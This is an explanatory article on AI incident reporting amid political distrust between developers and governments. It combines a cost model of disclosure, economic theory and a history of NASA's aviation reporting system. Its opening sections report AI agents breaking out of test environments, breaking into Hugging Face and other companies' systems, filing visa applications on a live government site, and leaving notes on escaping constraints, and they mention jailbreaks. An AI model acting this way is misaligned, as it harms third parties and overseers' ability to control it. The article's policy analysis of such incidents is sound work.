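# AI incident disclosure when developers and governments distrust each other politically

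## What incident disclosure is and who distrusts whom

AI incident disclosure is the practice of telling people outside an organisation that an AI system has caused harm, escaped its limits or come close to doing so. An incident report is a single account of such an event, given to an outside body by someone who knows of it. Engineers and regulators want these reports because they show what fails and how often, but a developer's political opponents can use the same facts against it. In October 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public web form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a department official who said that none of the applications were processed and that nobody had hacked the department's systems.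 Engineers can learn from this report how a test spills over onto a live government website, while an official who dislikes Anthropic can cite it as proof that the company abuses government systems. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on advanced AI, described the incidents as "fraudulent" and said the disclosure showed why the president had created their task force.

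### Four kinds of disclosure

The word "disclosure" covers several acts with different audiences. A reporter sends a confidential report, whether required or voluntary, to an authority (the recipient), which keeps it from the public. After OpenAI's models escaped an internal test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI reported the incident to the European Union's AI Office, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Confidentiality comes in degrees. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes open, confidential and anonymous reporters by who has access to their identity. Secrecy about the contents is a separate matter, and without a legal rule the recipient can reveal them whenever it wishes. The Super Intelligence Force gave a news outlet its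 statement about Anthropic on the day that Anthropic contacted it.

A notice to those affected lets them protect themselves or repair the damage. All 50 US states require companies to send such notices after breaches that expose certain personal information (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Many AI incidents expose no personal data, and then the company largely decides when and how to give notice. Fischer and Presta report that when an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. When the affected party is a government agency, as here and in the visa case, the company cannot warn it without also informing a government that might punish the company.

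A public statement reaches everyone at once, including other developers who may have the same fault in their systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, revisits three incidents the company had reported in July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems because of a misconfigured test environment. Investors, competitors and election candidates read such statements too. Some public statements are compulsory. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors.

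An insider's complaint comes from an employee or contractor who bypasses the company and goes to an authority or the public. It is most valuable when the company has kept silent. In September 2026 the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in a post on X and called for a pause in AI development. His post was more a warning about the industry's direction than an account of one event. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the companies treated it as a chance to draw attention to their own safety work.

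One incident can lead to several of these disclosures, in an order nobody planned. Hugging Face had told law enforcement and the public about the attack on it by 16 July, about five days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible (Klonick 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). Later that month Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how to escape the company's constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were related to the breach, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

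### Mandatory reports, voluntary reports and near misses

Mandatory reporting laws fix which events a company must report, to whom and how fast, while voluntary reporting leaves those decisions to the company. A mandate covers only the events that fit its legal definition, so a company can comply fully and still not disclose an alarming event. Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly qualified as a "critical safety incident", which the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report. Merken and Scarcella describe the same gap at the federal level, where a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to publish it unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule. Much of the reporting therefore depends on the companies' own choice and on their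 guess about what the recipient will do.

A near miss is an event that caused no harm but easily could have. Wei and Heim place it in a sequence that begins with a hazard, a condition of the system such as a test model's ability to reach the live internet. A situation arises when the hazard combines with outside circumstances, such as when a practice form fails to load and the model can reach the real one. If the model then acts, the result is a harm event if anyone is harmed and a near miss otherwise.

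By that measure the visa applications look like a near miss, but they look like a full incident under the federal guidance that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in mid-October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises limits set by its operator, even if it affects no one outside the developer. They reserve "near-miss" for an event that fell short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Because definitions differ, two developers with identical records could report different numbers of incidents, and an outsider who compared the totals might wrongly suspect one of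 them of hiding something.

Hoefer argues for collecting near misses because together they can reveal what almost fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. Near misses are also the easiest events for a company to keep to itself. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own systems and could report it without OpenAI, but a near miss inside a laboratory has no victim who could report it.

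### Learning and accountability

People ask for incident reports for two purposes, which Wei and Heim call safety learning and accountability. Safety learning means that developers and others change their practices to prevent a repeat, while accountability means that an authority orders corrections or imposes penalties for past harm. Wei and Heim write that reporting systems rarely pursue both because the goals often require opposite designs. In their example, a voluntary scheme that asks companies to report directly to a regulator fails if the prospect of a fine deters companies from reporting. They suggest building separate systems. One could be a voluntary channel modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's, and another could take reports from citizens and lead to audits.

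Accountability still matters. Klonick attributes the Hugging Face breach to an ordinary firm cutting corners. She argues that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test and set up its containment badly, and that a third party bore the consequences while no one was clearly liable. Sharing lessons among engineers would not have compensated Hugging Face.

Accountability also differs from political use, which means using a report to reward, punish or discredit someone for their politics rather than to fix the reported problem. Fining a company for a badly secured test is accountability, even if the fine is harsh, but it becomes political use if the agency would not have fined a friendlier company. An observer who sees only one case can seldom tell which has happened, because the agency gives the same reasons either way.

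### What makes distrust political

Political distrust is the expectation that another party will make, withhold, interpret or use an incident report for political advantage or retaliation. It need not follow partisan lines, since a dispute over how the armed forces may use AI is enough to cause it.

Companies also have non-political reasons to withhold reports. Hoefer writes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. All of that is useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A report may also reveal trade secrets, such as how a developer trains or tests its models. A developer would have these ordinary fears under any government, because they depend on the report's contents and the law. A fear is ordinary rather than political if the expected response to the same incident would stay the same with the other party in power, or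 if the incident were attributed to a company with the opposite political views.

Real cases can mix safety concerns with political ones. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with a concern that people could jailbreak Anthropic's strongest models (get them to ignore their safeguards). The next night the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the models offline. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order on cybersecurity and had released the models knowing of the risk. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of one of them. These disagreements concern safety, but a source familiar with the administration's thinking also faulted the company for not appreciating "the ideological differences". The administration also considered a security expert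 enlisted by Anthropic to be a "radical Democrat", though an expert's party has no bearing on whether a jailbreak works. The episode does not settle how the government would have treated a company it liked, and that uncertainty is enough to sustain distrust.

### Four forms of political distrust

A company may fear that officials will punish it for its politics. In August 2026 the federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on the use of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). The case concerned the company's stand on surveillance and autonomous weapons, not an incident report, so it supports the fear by analogy, since officials who punish criticism might also punish candid disclosure of incidents. The administration was expected to contest the ruling. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, had denied in October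 2025 that he was targeting Anthropic and said the company had chosen to present itself as the administration's foe (Fortune, 2025).

Officials may believe that a company hides its incidents, or that it publicises danger to get the regulation it wants. Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules in favour of the firms they are supposed to restrain. Vice President JD Vance had suggested in February 2025 that companies that ask for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

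A company that reports an incident late or in little detail may be suspected of hiding something, but a prompt, detailed report can look like lobbying. Both suspicions have some basis. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. But delay can have an innocent cause. Fortune (2026) reported that when other AI executives demanded more details of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that the investigation was still going on. The company later published a technical report. On lobbying, experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI, with stock market listings ahead, appeared to be using warnings about their own systems to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety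 rules, though a company with that motive can still be describing a real incident.

Parts of the public distrust the companies, the government or both, and may suspect the two of collusion. After the Hugging Face breach, users of the social network Bluesky told Platformer's columnist that it was a marketing stunt for OpenAI. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called the idea ridiculous. Replies to one person's posts do not measure public opinion. Klonick does not think OpenAI staged the breach, but she finds that it told the story to advertise the power of its models. People who suspect a bargain between companies and government can also point to some facts, though none shows that anyone suppressed a report. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to Huamani, and ABC News noted that President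 Trump has struck deals with Silicon Valley firms that tie the economy more closely to their success.

Finally, federal, state and foreign governments distrust one another, and a company may owe several of them a report on the same incident. Sacks has argued that state AI rules risk creating a "patchwork" that would stifle innovation, and he held Anthropic mainly responsible for what he called a state "regulatory frenzy". Such opposition often leads to calls for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Federal officials may then see a company that reports to a state as taking the state's side. Foreign regulators also apply their own standards. The EU's AI Office, for example, judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation.

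### The US position in December 2026

No general federal statute requires AI developers to report dangerous incidents. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require this, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican unveiled the day after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Existing federal law covers some incidents indirectly, through companies' duties to investors and the Federal Trade Commission's power to pursue companies that misrepresent their products' safety. Three states have gone further by passing laws on critical safety incidents. California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the beginning of 2027.

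The October guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA is voluntary. But on 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force told all developers of advanced AI to disclose incidents immediately and called the process "not optional". Curi and colleagues observed that the statement did not make clear what penalties a company would face for not complying, or how the government would enforce the demand.

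## How distrust changes the decision to report

A company that discovers an incident can report it or keep quiet, and either choice may harm the company. A simple model illustrates how much political distrust it takes to change the decision. The model is this reference's own, and its numbers are hypothetical.

### The reporting model

Suppose the company keeps quiet. With probability d someone finds out anyway, perhaps a victim, a journalist, an auditor or a whistleblower. The company then pays a penalty P for hiding the incident and suffers damage H from the exposure, such as lost customers. On average, silence costs

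d(P + H)

If the company reports, it pays a handling cost c, mostly staff and lawyers' time. It also bears ordinary liability L, which covers the fines, lawsuits and lost trade secrets that would follow under any government. With probability m, someone puts the report to political use, which does damage M. On average, reporting costs

c + L + mM

A company that cares only about average cost reports when c + L + mM is less than d(P + H). The highest chance of political use that it will tolerate is therefore

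m* = [d(P + H) − c − L] / M

Suppose d = 0.3, P = 10, H = 40, c = 1, L = 8 and M = 60, with sums of money in millions of dollars. Silence then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 50 = 15, while reporting costs 1 + 8 = 9 before any political loss. Political use of the report would add a loss of 60, so the two options have the same expected cost when the chance of political use is 6/60, which gives m* = 0.10. A company that estimates this chance at 8% reports, and one that estimates it at 12% stays silent, even if both had the same incident under the same law.

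Tripling the penalty for concealment to P = 30 raises m* to 0.20, and cutting it to P = 1 lowers m* to 0.055. P includes the fines in state AI laws. With d = 0.3, the penalty must rise by 2 million to offset each extra percentage point of political risk.

If P goes back to 10 and the chance of discovery falls to d = 0.1, the company loses only 5 by staying silent. It still loses 9 by reporting, so it does not report even if m = 0. Near misses inside a laboratory are probably often like this. In such cases, reassuring the company about politics would not lead it to report, and an observer would be wrong to blame distrust for its silence.

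Nobody knows the true value of m. The August ruling against the Pentagon gives a developer reason to set m above zero, but two companies can still reach different estimates from the ruling. A company that sells a lot to the government will also have a larger M.

### Reports that outlast an administration

Officials can use a stored report long after the people who received it have left office. If the chance of political misuse is 5% under each of three successive administrations, the chance that at least one of them misuses the report is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). In the worked example, the company would tolerate 5% but not 14%, so it could have good reason to refuse even if it trusts the officials who ask for the report.

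This sum treats the three administrations as independent and counts a loss in ten years as heavily as a loss tomorrow. A company that discounts the future would worry less. The total would also be about 14% if two friendly administrations each posed a 1% risk and a hostile one posed a 12% risk. In that case, a promise from the present government would do little to reduce the total, because most of the risk comes from a government that did not make the promise. A rule requiring the recipient to delete reports after a fixed period would help, as would a statute that later officials cannot easily set aside.

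### Which term each design changes

The table sets out the main designs, with an example of what each does to m* in the worked case.

| Design | Effect in the model | Example | New m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and protection for whistleblowers | Raise d | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Penalties for concealment | Raise P | 10 to 30 | 0.20 |
| One short form for all authorities | Lowers c | 1 to 0.5 | 0.11 |
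| Safe harbour (reduced or no liability for those who report on stated conditions) | Lowers L | 8 to 4 | 0.17 |
| Confidentiality of the report's contents | Lowers M | 60 to 30 | 0.20 |
| Use limit (a legal rule on what the recipient may do with the report) | Lowers m if officials obey it, and L if it bans use in enforcement | m from 12% to 6% | 0.10, unchanged |
| Intermediary (a recipient with no power to punish, between reporter and regulator) | Lowers m | m from 12% to 6% | 0.10, unchanged |
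| De-identification (removing details that show who reported or whom the report concerns) | Lowers m, and often L | m from 12% to 6% | 0.10, unchanged |

The last three designs work by bringing the company's estimate of m below the threshold. The table does not rank the designs, because the example changes are not equally easy to make. It does suggest that simpler paperwork alone achieves little when handling is a small part of the cost.

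Ordinary liability may deter more reports than politics does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on AI insurance, says that policyholders and insurers who want to limit liability sometimes turn to lawyers before safety engineers, then suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and predicts the same with AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for AI agents, also links under-reporting to fear of exposing intellectual property, and cites the verification gap in the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. A safe harbour addresses the fear of liability, but it doesn't address the fear of exposing intellectual property unless the recipient also keeps the report's contents secret.

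Removing names from a report may not hide who filed it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that if the categories in an incident database are very fine, a rare combination of them can identify the reporter. Coarser categories protect the reporter better, but engineers learn less from them. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an official may be able to guess which one filed a report from the type of model and the month.

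Raising d and P has a different weakness. The government that a company distrusts may also decide which companies to audit and whether they concealed anything. If officials can aim the penalty for concealment at their opponents, a higher P gives them another way to harm those opponents. A company would then be more afraid to stay silent but would trust the recipient no more than before.

### Self-reporting in economic theory

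Economists have mostly studied the decision to report without considering politics. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to a model in which the authorities catch only some of those who cause harm. In the model, self-reporting has two advantages. The authorities save resources because they don't need to detect people who come forward, and those who report face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one, which benefits people who dislike risk.

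The possibility of political use makes the losses from reporting much less certain. In the worked example, when the chance of political use is 10% (m = 0.10), a company loses 15 on average whether it reports or stays silent. But a silent company loses at most 50, while a company that reports can lose 69 (9 in ordinary costs and 60 in political damage). A company that mainly fears a loss it could not survive may therefore stay silent even when the chance of political use is below 10%.

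Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, come closer to the AI case. They model firms that must report security breaches to an authority, which audits some of them at random and penalises any breach they failed to report. In the workshop version of 2015, Laube and Böhme show that a firm reports only if the chance of an audit is at least

disclosure cost / (disclosure cost + sanction)

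This is the reporting test above with politics left out. The chance of an audit is d and the sanction is P. Disclosure harms the firm equally whether the firm reports the incident or an auditor exposes it, so H equals c + L. If disclosure harms the firm at all, no sanction, however large, will make it report without audits.

If the disclosure cost and the sanction are equal, the authority has to audit half of all firms. Germany had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme calculated that it would need more than 40,000 audits. Political distrust would raise the necessary audit rate. If reporting also carried an expected political cost half as large as the disclosure cost, the rate would be 75%. If the two costs were equal, it would be 100%, and if the political cost were any higher, audits alone would not be enough at that level of sanction.

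There are few frontier AI developers, so an authority could audit all of them often, but auditors cannot distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Both face the sanction, so raising it also hurts the firm that didn't know. AI developers do miss incidents. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act outside their limits, reports that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents and that the company's offline monitoring does not cover all internal use. It also reports that data from Transluce, an AI research organisation, moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. When a company corrects its count after a discovery like that, the audit result fits either explanation, so a friendly official can attribute the error to ignorance and a hostile one can call it concealment.

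Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be difficult to set sanctions so that breach reporting laws benefit society, even if the authority makes good use of the reports. The case for these laws is strongest when a breach at one firm endangers many others, disclosure places little burden on firms, firms detect most of their breaches, and the authority can turn reports into useful advice. AI developers may well meet the first condition, since several of them can have the same fault in their test environments. Political distrust increases the burden of disclosure, and it can also weaken the authority's advice if companies suspect that the advice serves a political party.

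### How an audience reads a disclosure

A report also has to persuade whoever receives it. Imagine two readers who both start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a certain danger from an AI system is real. Both believe that if it is real, the company will disclose it 90% of the time. They disagree about how often the company would announce such a danger if it were not real, perhaps to win regulation that hurts its competitors. Call that chance f. After a disclosure, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the danger is real as

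(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f)

Suppose two readers both think there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious, and a 90% chance that the developer would disclose it if it were. Let f be the chance that the developer would make the same disclosure if the danger were not serious. After reading the disclosure, a trusting reader who sets f at 10% raises the estimate from 20% to 69%, while a suspicious reader who sets f at 60% raises it only to 27%. Both reason correctly from the same disclosure. When David Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering, he is in effect claiming that f is high. If f were 90%, the estimate would stay at 20%, because the developer would be equally likely to make the disclosure whether or not the danger was serious.

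More detail from the company will do little to persuade the suspicious reader, who doubts its motive for speaking at all, but outside confirmation can do more. If an independent examiner confirms 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of unreal ones, a confirmation raises the trusting reader's belief that the danger is real from 69% to 95%, a gain of 26 points. It raises the suspicious reader's belief from 27% to 77%, a gain of 50 points, because that reader had taken the company's own word as such weak evidence.

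The gain depends on how much the reader trusts the examiner. If the suspicious reader believes that the examiner would also confirm 60% of dangers that are not real, the estimate rises only to 36%. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how buyers learn about product quality, similarly notes that buyers may trust a third party more than a seller, but that whether they should depends on the third party's incentives. One example is stock analysts whose employers underwrite the shares that the analysts rate. In a political dispute, the suspected tie may be to a political party, as it was with the security expert whom Anthropic enlisted in the jailbreak dispute. A useful examiner is therefore one whom the company's critics would have accepted before they knew the result.

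### When silence counts as bad news

A well-known result in economics suggests that companies would disclose everything even if no law required it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who can withhold facts about a product, or state them vaguely, but cannot lie. The buyer assumes that any missing fact is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal every fact. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

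Suppose five developers have had zero, one, two, three and four incidents. The developer with none says so. The public now knows that each silent developer has had at least one, and assumes an average of 2.5. The developer with one incident would rather admit to it than be assumed to have had 2.5, so it discloses too. The same reasoning then applies to the developers with two and three, until only the developer with four is silent and the public can infer that it has had the most.

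The argument holds only under several conditions, and AI incident disclosure fails most of them. Disclosure must be free, but a developer faces c, L and mM. The audience must be able to check what the developer discloses and know that it has something to disclose. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites a 1985 result by Ronald Dye that when some sellers do not know the quality of their own goods, sellers with bad news keep quiet and pass for sellers with no news. A developer that has found an incident can likewise pass for one that has found nothing.

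Political distrust can make it easier for a company to conceal a serious incident. If everyone knows that companies fear political use of their reports, a company's silence has a plausible innocent explanation, even when the company is hiding something serious. Protecting companies that report from political use of their disclosures would weaken that explanation. People could then infer more from the silence of companies that still don't report, even if they never see any reports themselves.

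The audience must also be sceptical enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment where one player held private information and could reveal it to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. The experiment shows that people can profit from saying nothing, but its players had no political loyalties, so it does not show how partisans would read a company's silence.

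The last condition concerns what the audience wants. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, model a risk-averse firm that is unsure of its audience's preferences. They compare it to a politician who could publish old tax returns but does not know whether voters would admire or resent a high income. Extreme information is the riskiest to reveal because audiences differ most over it, so in their model firms with extreme information stay silent and firms with middling information disclose.

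An AI developer may not know how a government will react to a disclosure. One administration may treat a report of a grave danger as responsible candour, and the next may treat it as lobbying. A finding that a feared danger is slight could annoy the first and please the second. Even if the gains and losses average out, a cautious company prefers silence, because the consequences of silence depend less on who is in power. It would publish its unremarkable incidents and withhold the ones that would teach people most. In the published version of their work, Bond and Zeng also find that firms disclose less when rules require disclosure to be entirely public. That favours a confidential channel to one known recipient, provided the company can predict that recipient's reaction.

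### What the model leaves out

The reporting model assumes that companies decide by weighing the consequences of reporting, but some report because the law requires it or because their staff think it is right. An engineer trained to report failures may do so without estimating m. Such professional norms could sustain reporting even when the model predicts that a company will not report, though they could also weaken if colleagues see a report used against the person who made it.

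The model also covers only one decision, but developers and agencies deal with each other for years. A company that reports honestly several times, even when the news is embarrassing, gives a suspicious reader grounds to lower f. An agency that misuses one report may not receive later ones. This gives its leaders a reason for restraint if they expect to stay long enough to need those reports, but less of one if they will leave in a year.

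The model also omits two factors, which makes reporting look worse than it is. First, the company may get something back for reporting, such as a warning about a fault that a competitor has already found. Second, political opponents can also exploit an incident that the company tried to hide. If the probability m and damage M are the same in that case, and H does not already include that damage, the expected loss from staying silent increases, and the tolerable chance in the worked example rises from one in ten to about one in seven.

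## Aviation and railways: reports sent to NASA instead of the regulator

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, which cannot punish them. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an intermediary. It removes names from the reports, a step called de-identification, and passes useful information to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can fine pilots or suspend their licences.

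### From the crash of TWA 514 to the NASA system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington, diverted to Dulles airport because of crosswinds. The crew misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The aircraft hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

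Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place, narrowly missed the mountain and discovered the error only after landing. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper arguing for confidential reporting, says the pilots told United's new internal reporting programme and United warned its own pilots. The paper blames the lack of any means of telling other airlines. However, Linda Connell, who later directed the ASRS, says in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), that United had told the FAA that the wording of approach clearances confused its crews. She says the FAA did not know what to do with the information. If so, a report did reach the regulator, but nobody there was ready to act on it.

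The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, by William Reynard, who directed the ASRS from 1980 to 1996, describes its terms. The FAA promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. It also waived discipline for people who reported promptly, unless the event involved a crime, an accident, reckless operation, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Pilots were still wary of giving such facts to the agency that enforced the rules. Connell recalls that the programme received no reports in six months, and that the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that it could not be the agency receiving them. The union proposed that NASA receive them instead.

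*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) dates the proposal for the NASA system to June 1975 and the agreement between the two agencies to 15 August. The FAA had therefore agreed to hand over the work less than four months after its own programme began, and pilots who knew this had a reason to wait for the NASA system.

NASA opened its reporting system on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in three months. The FAA had already offered both a waiver and a promise not to use the reports, so the main change was who received them. The comparison with the FAA's programme is rough, because that programme had little time to become known, but it suggests that pilots trusted a promise of protection more when the agency that held their names had no power to punish them.

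About 99% of the first people to report to NASA gave their names. Billings and colleagues took this as a sign of trust, but reporters had to give their names to get a receipt. The pilots were also afraid for ordinary reasons rather than political ones.

### How NASA handles a report

Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude and an airliner descends 500 feet too low before the captain notices. The first officer fills in a form telling NASA what happened and why. According to NASA, over 99% of reports now arrive electronically, and airlines can also forward copies from their internal systems.

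The top of the form is an identity strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps it with the date and eventually returns it to the first officer as a receipt, keeping no copy. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look for crimes and accidents, which NASA must pass on, and for hazards that need an urgent warning. If the account is unclear, an analyst may telephone the first officer. NASA therefore has to know who the reporter is for a short time, during which the reporter depends on NASA's discretion.

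Analysts then replace the names of people and companies, along with aircraft names and numbers, with neutral substitutes. An airport often becomes "ZZZ", for example. If the captain also filed a report, NASA merges the two into one record. The reports chosen for full analysis get standard codes and a final check before they enter a public database. NASA destroys the originals, so a court or a later administration that demanded them would get only text without names.

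If the first officer's error came from a confusing chart, NASA can send an alert to whoever is able to fix the chart. It issues Alert Bulletins for urgent hazards and For Your Information notices for lesser ones, but it cannot order anyone to act. Its analysts are not allowed to check a reporter's story with other people, so the alerts describe alleged hazards, which the FAA and other recipients then check. By August 1976, recipients had replied to 108 of the first 130 alerts. In 70 of the replies, the recipient had acted, was acting or planned to act, though in 19 of those cases the work had begun before the alert arrived. In another 27 replies, the recipient found the information inadequate or wrong, or found no problem in the system.

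An intermediary can also reveal a regulator's misjudgement. Connell describes a solar power plant in the California desert that the FAA had approved but whose mirrors dazzled pilots. Pilots reported the glare to NASA, which issued an alert, and the warnings also reached the California Energy Commission. The operators eventually repositioned the mirrors.

### What the law protects

Reynard distinguishes "use immunity", a use limit that restricts what the FAA may do with a report, from "transactional immunity", a safe harbour that protects the reporter from a penalty for the event itself.

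Since 1979, a federal regulation has barred the FAA from using reports submitted to NASA, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action (14 CFR 91.25, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*). The only exception is information about accidents or criminal offences, which the rule excludes from the programme. NASA sends both kinds of report, with the reporter's name attached, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department (for crimes) or the National Transportation Safety Board (for accidents). For all other reports, the FAA has agreed not to seek the reporter's identity, and NASA has agreed not to disclose it to the FAA.

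None of this helps the first officer if the FAA learns of the altitude error from an air traffic controller. The safe harbour covers that situation. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular, states that the agency may still record a violation but will impose no fine or licence suspension if:

1. the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
2. it did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence;
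3. no FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event; and
4. the person proves that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known of it.

Pilots can use the returned strip to prove that they filed a report, so the FAA no longer needs to query NASA's records. In 1976 the FAA had to check with NASA, which kept a temporary file of the date, time, place and type of each event, without names, and destroyed each entry after 46 days. In the first three months the FAA queried this file 169 times and found a matching report in only 16 cases. Billings and colleagues concluded that the waiver had at most a small effect on enforcement. That was an early result, however, and pilots who expect the FAA to catch them have more reason to file once they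 all know about the waiver.

The waiver is less durable than use immunity. Use immunity is in a regulation, which an agency normally has to go through formal rulemaking to change, while the waiver is a policy in a circular that, by its own terms, lacks the force of law. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, after a controversy over whether reporters needed it. Reynard believes keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He also thinks a system could conceivably start without a waiver, but that use immunity is essential.

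The regulation also names NASA as the recipient. Connell considers this important to pilots' trust, because a rule that protected reports to any "third party" would have let officials choose a different recipient. The FAA's circular states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. The agencies involved are describing their own record, but a pilot whom the FAA had punished over a leaked report would have had good reason to complain publicly.

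### What the counts cannot show

By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots.

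The number of reports NASA receives does not measure how dangerous flying is. Annual reports rose from 90,100 in 2014 to 107,879 in 2019, fell by 39% in 2020 and were back at 106,087 in 2023. The fall does not show that flying became 39% safer, because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet that year. A rate would require a denominator, such as the number of flights, and reporters who are equally likely to report a given event. Neither condition is met. NASA warns that near collisions may seem more common in one area than in another because pilots in the first area know the reporting system better and are more willing to use it. It treats the number of reports on a type of event as a lower limit on how often such events occur.

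The public database contains only some of the reports in this already uneven collection. FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share that enter the database below 20%, and Connell puts it at about 7%. The system is better at showing that a hazard exists, and why people fell into it, than at showing how common it is. Reynard found that reports that looked trivial on arrival sometimes pointed to a real problem when combined with others.

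Report totals from AI developers would be misleading in the same way even if they all defined "near miss" identically, because a developer that monitored its systems better or feared the recipient less would report more.

### Airline programmes in labour disputes

In the 1990s airlines began setting up reporting programmes without an independent intermediary. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a committee of representatives from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA reviews reports from that airline's staff and agrees on corrections. Training and other corrective action are meant to replace FAA penalties and company discipline, except where an event appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification. This lets a company fix its own faults faster. But NASA's paper on confidential reporting warns that companies may be tempted to suppress embarrassing information,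 and that other airlines learn nothing unless the company shares its data. Most ASAPs supported sharing their data with NASA.

American Airlines opened the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 1994. By the end of 2008 there were nearly 170 at more than 70 operators, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). Delta's programme for pilots ended in 2006, and those at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. Each programme expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. At all four airlines, management and the pilots' union were in dispute over how the company treated pilots who filed reports. NBC DFW reported that the union at American accused the airline of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses.

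Both sides at every airline said they valued the programme, but they disagreed over whether a company may ever penalise a pilot who has admitted a mistake. Under the renewal rule, that disagreement was enough to halt reporting altogether. Delta reached an agreement in January 2009 to restore its programme, after more than two years without it.

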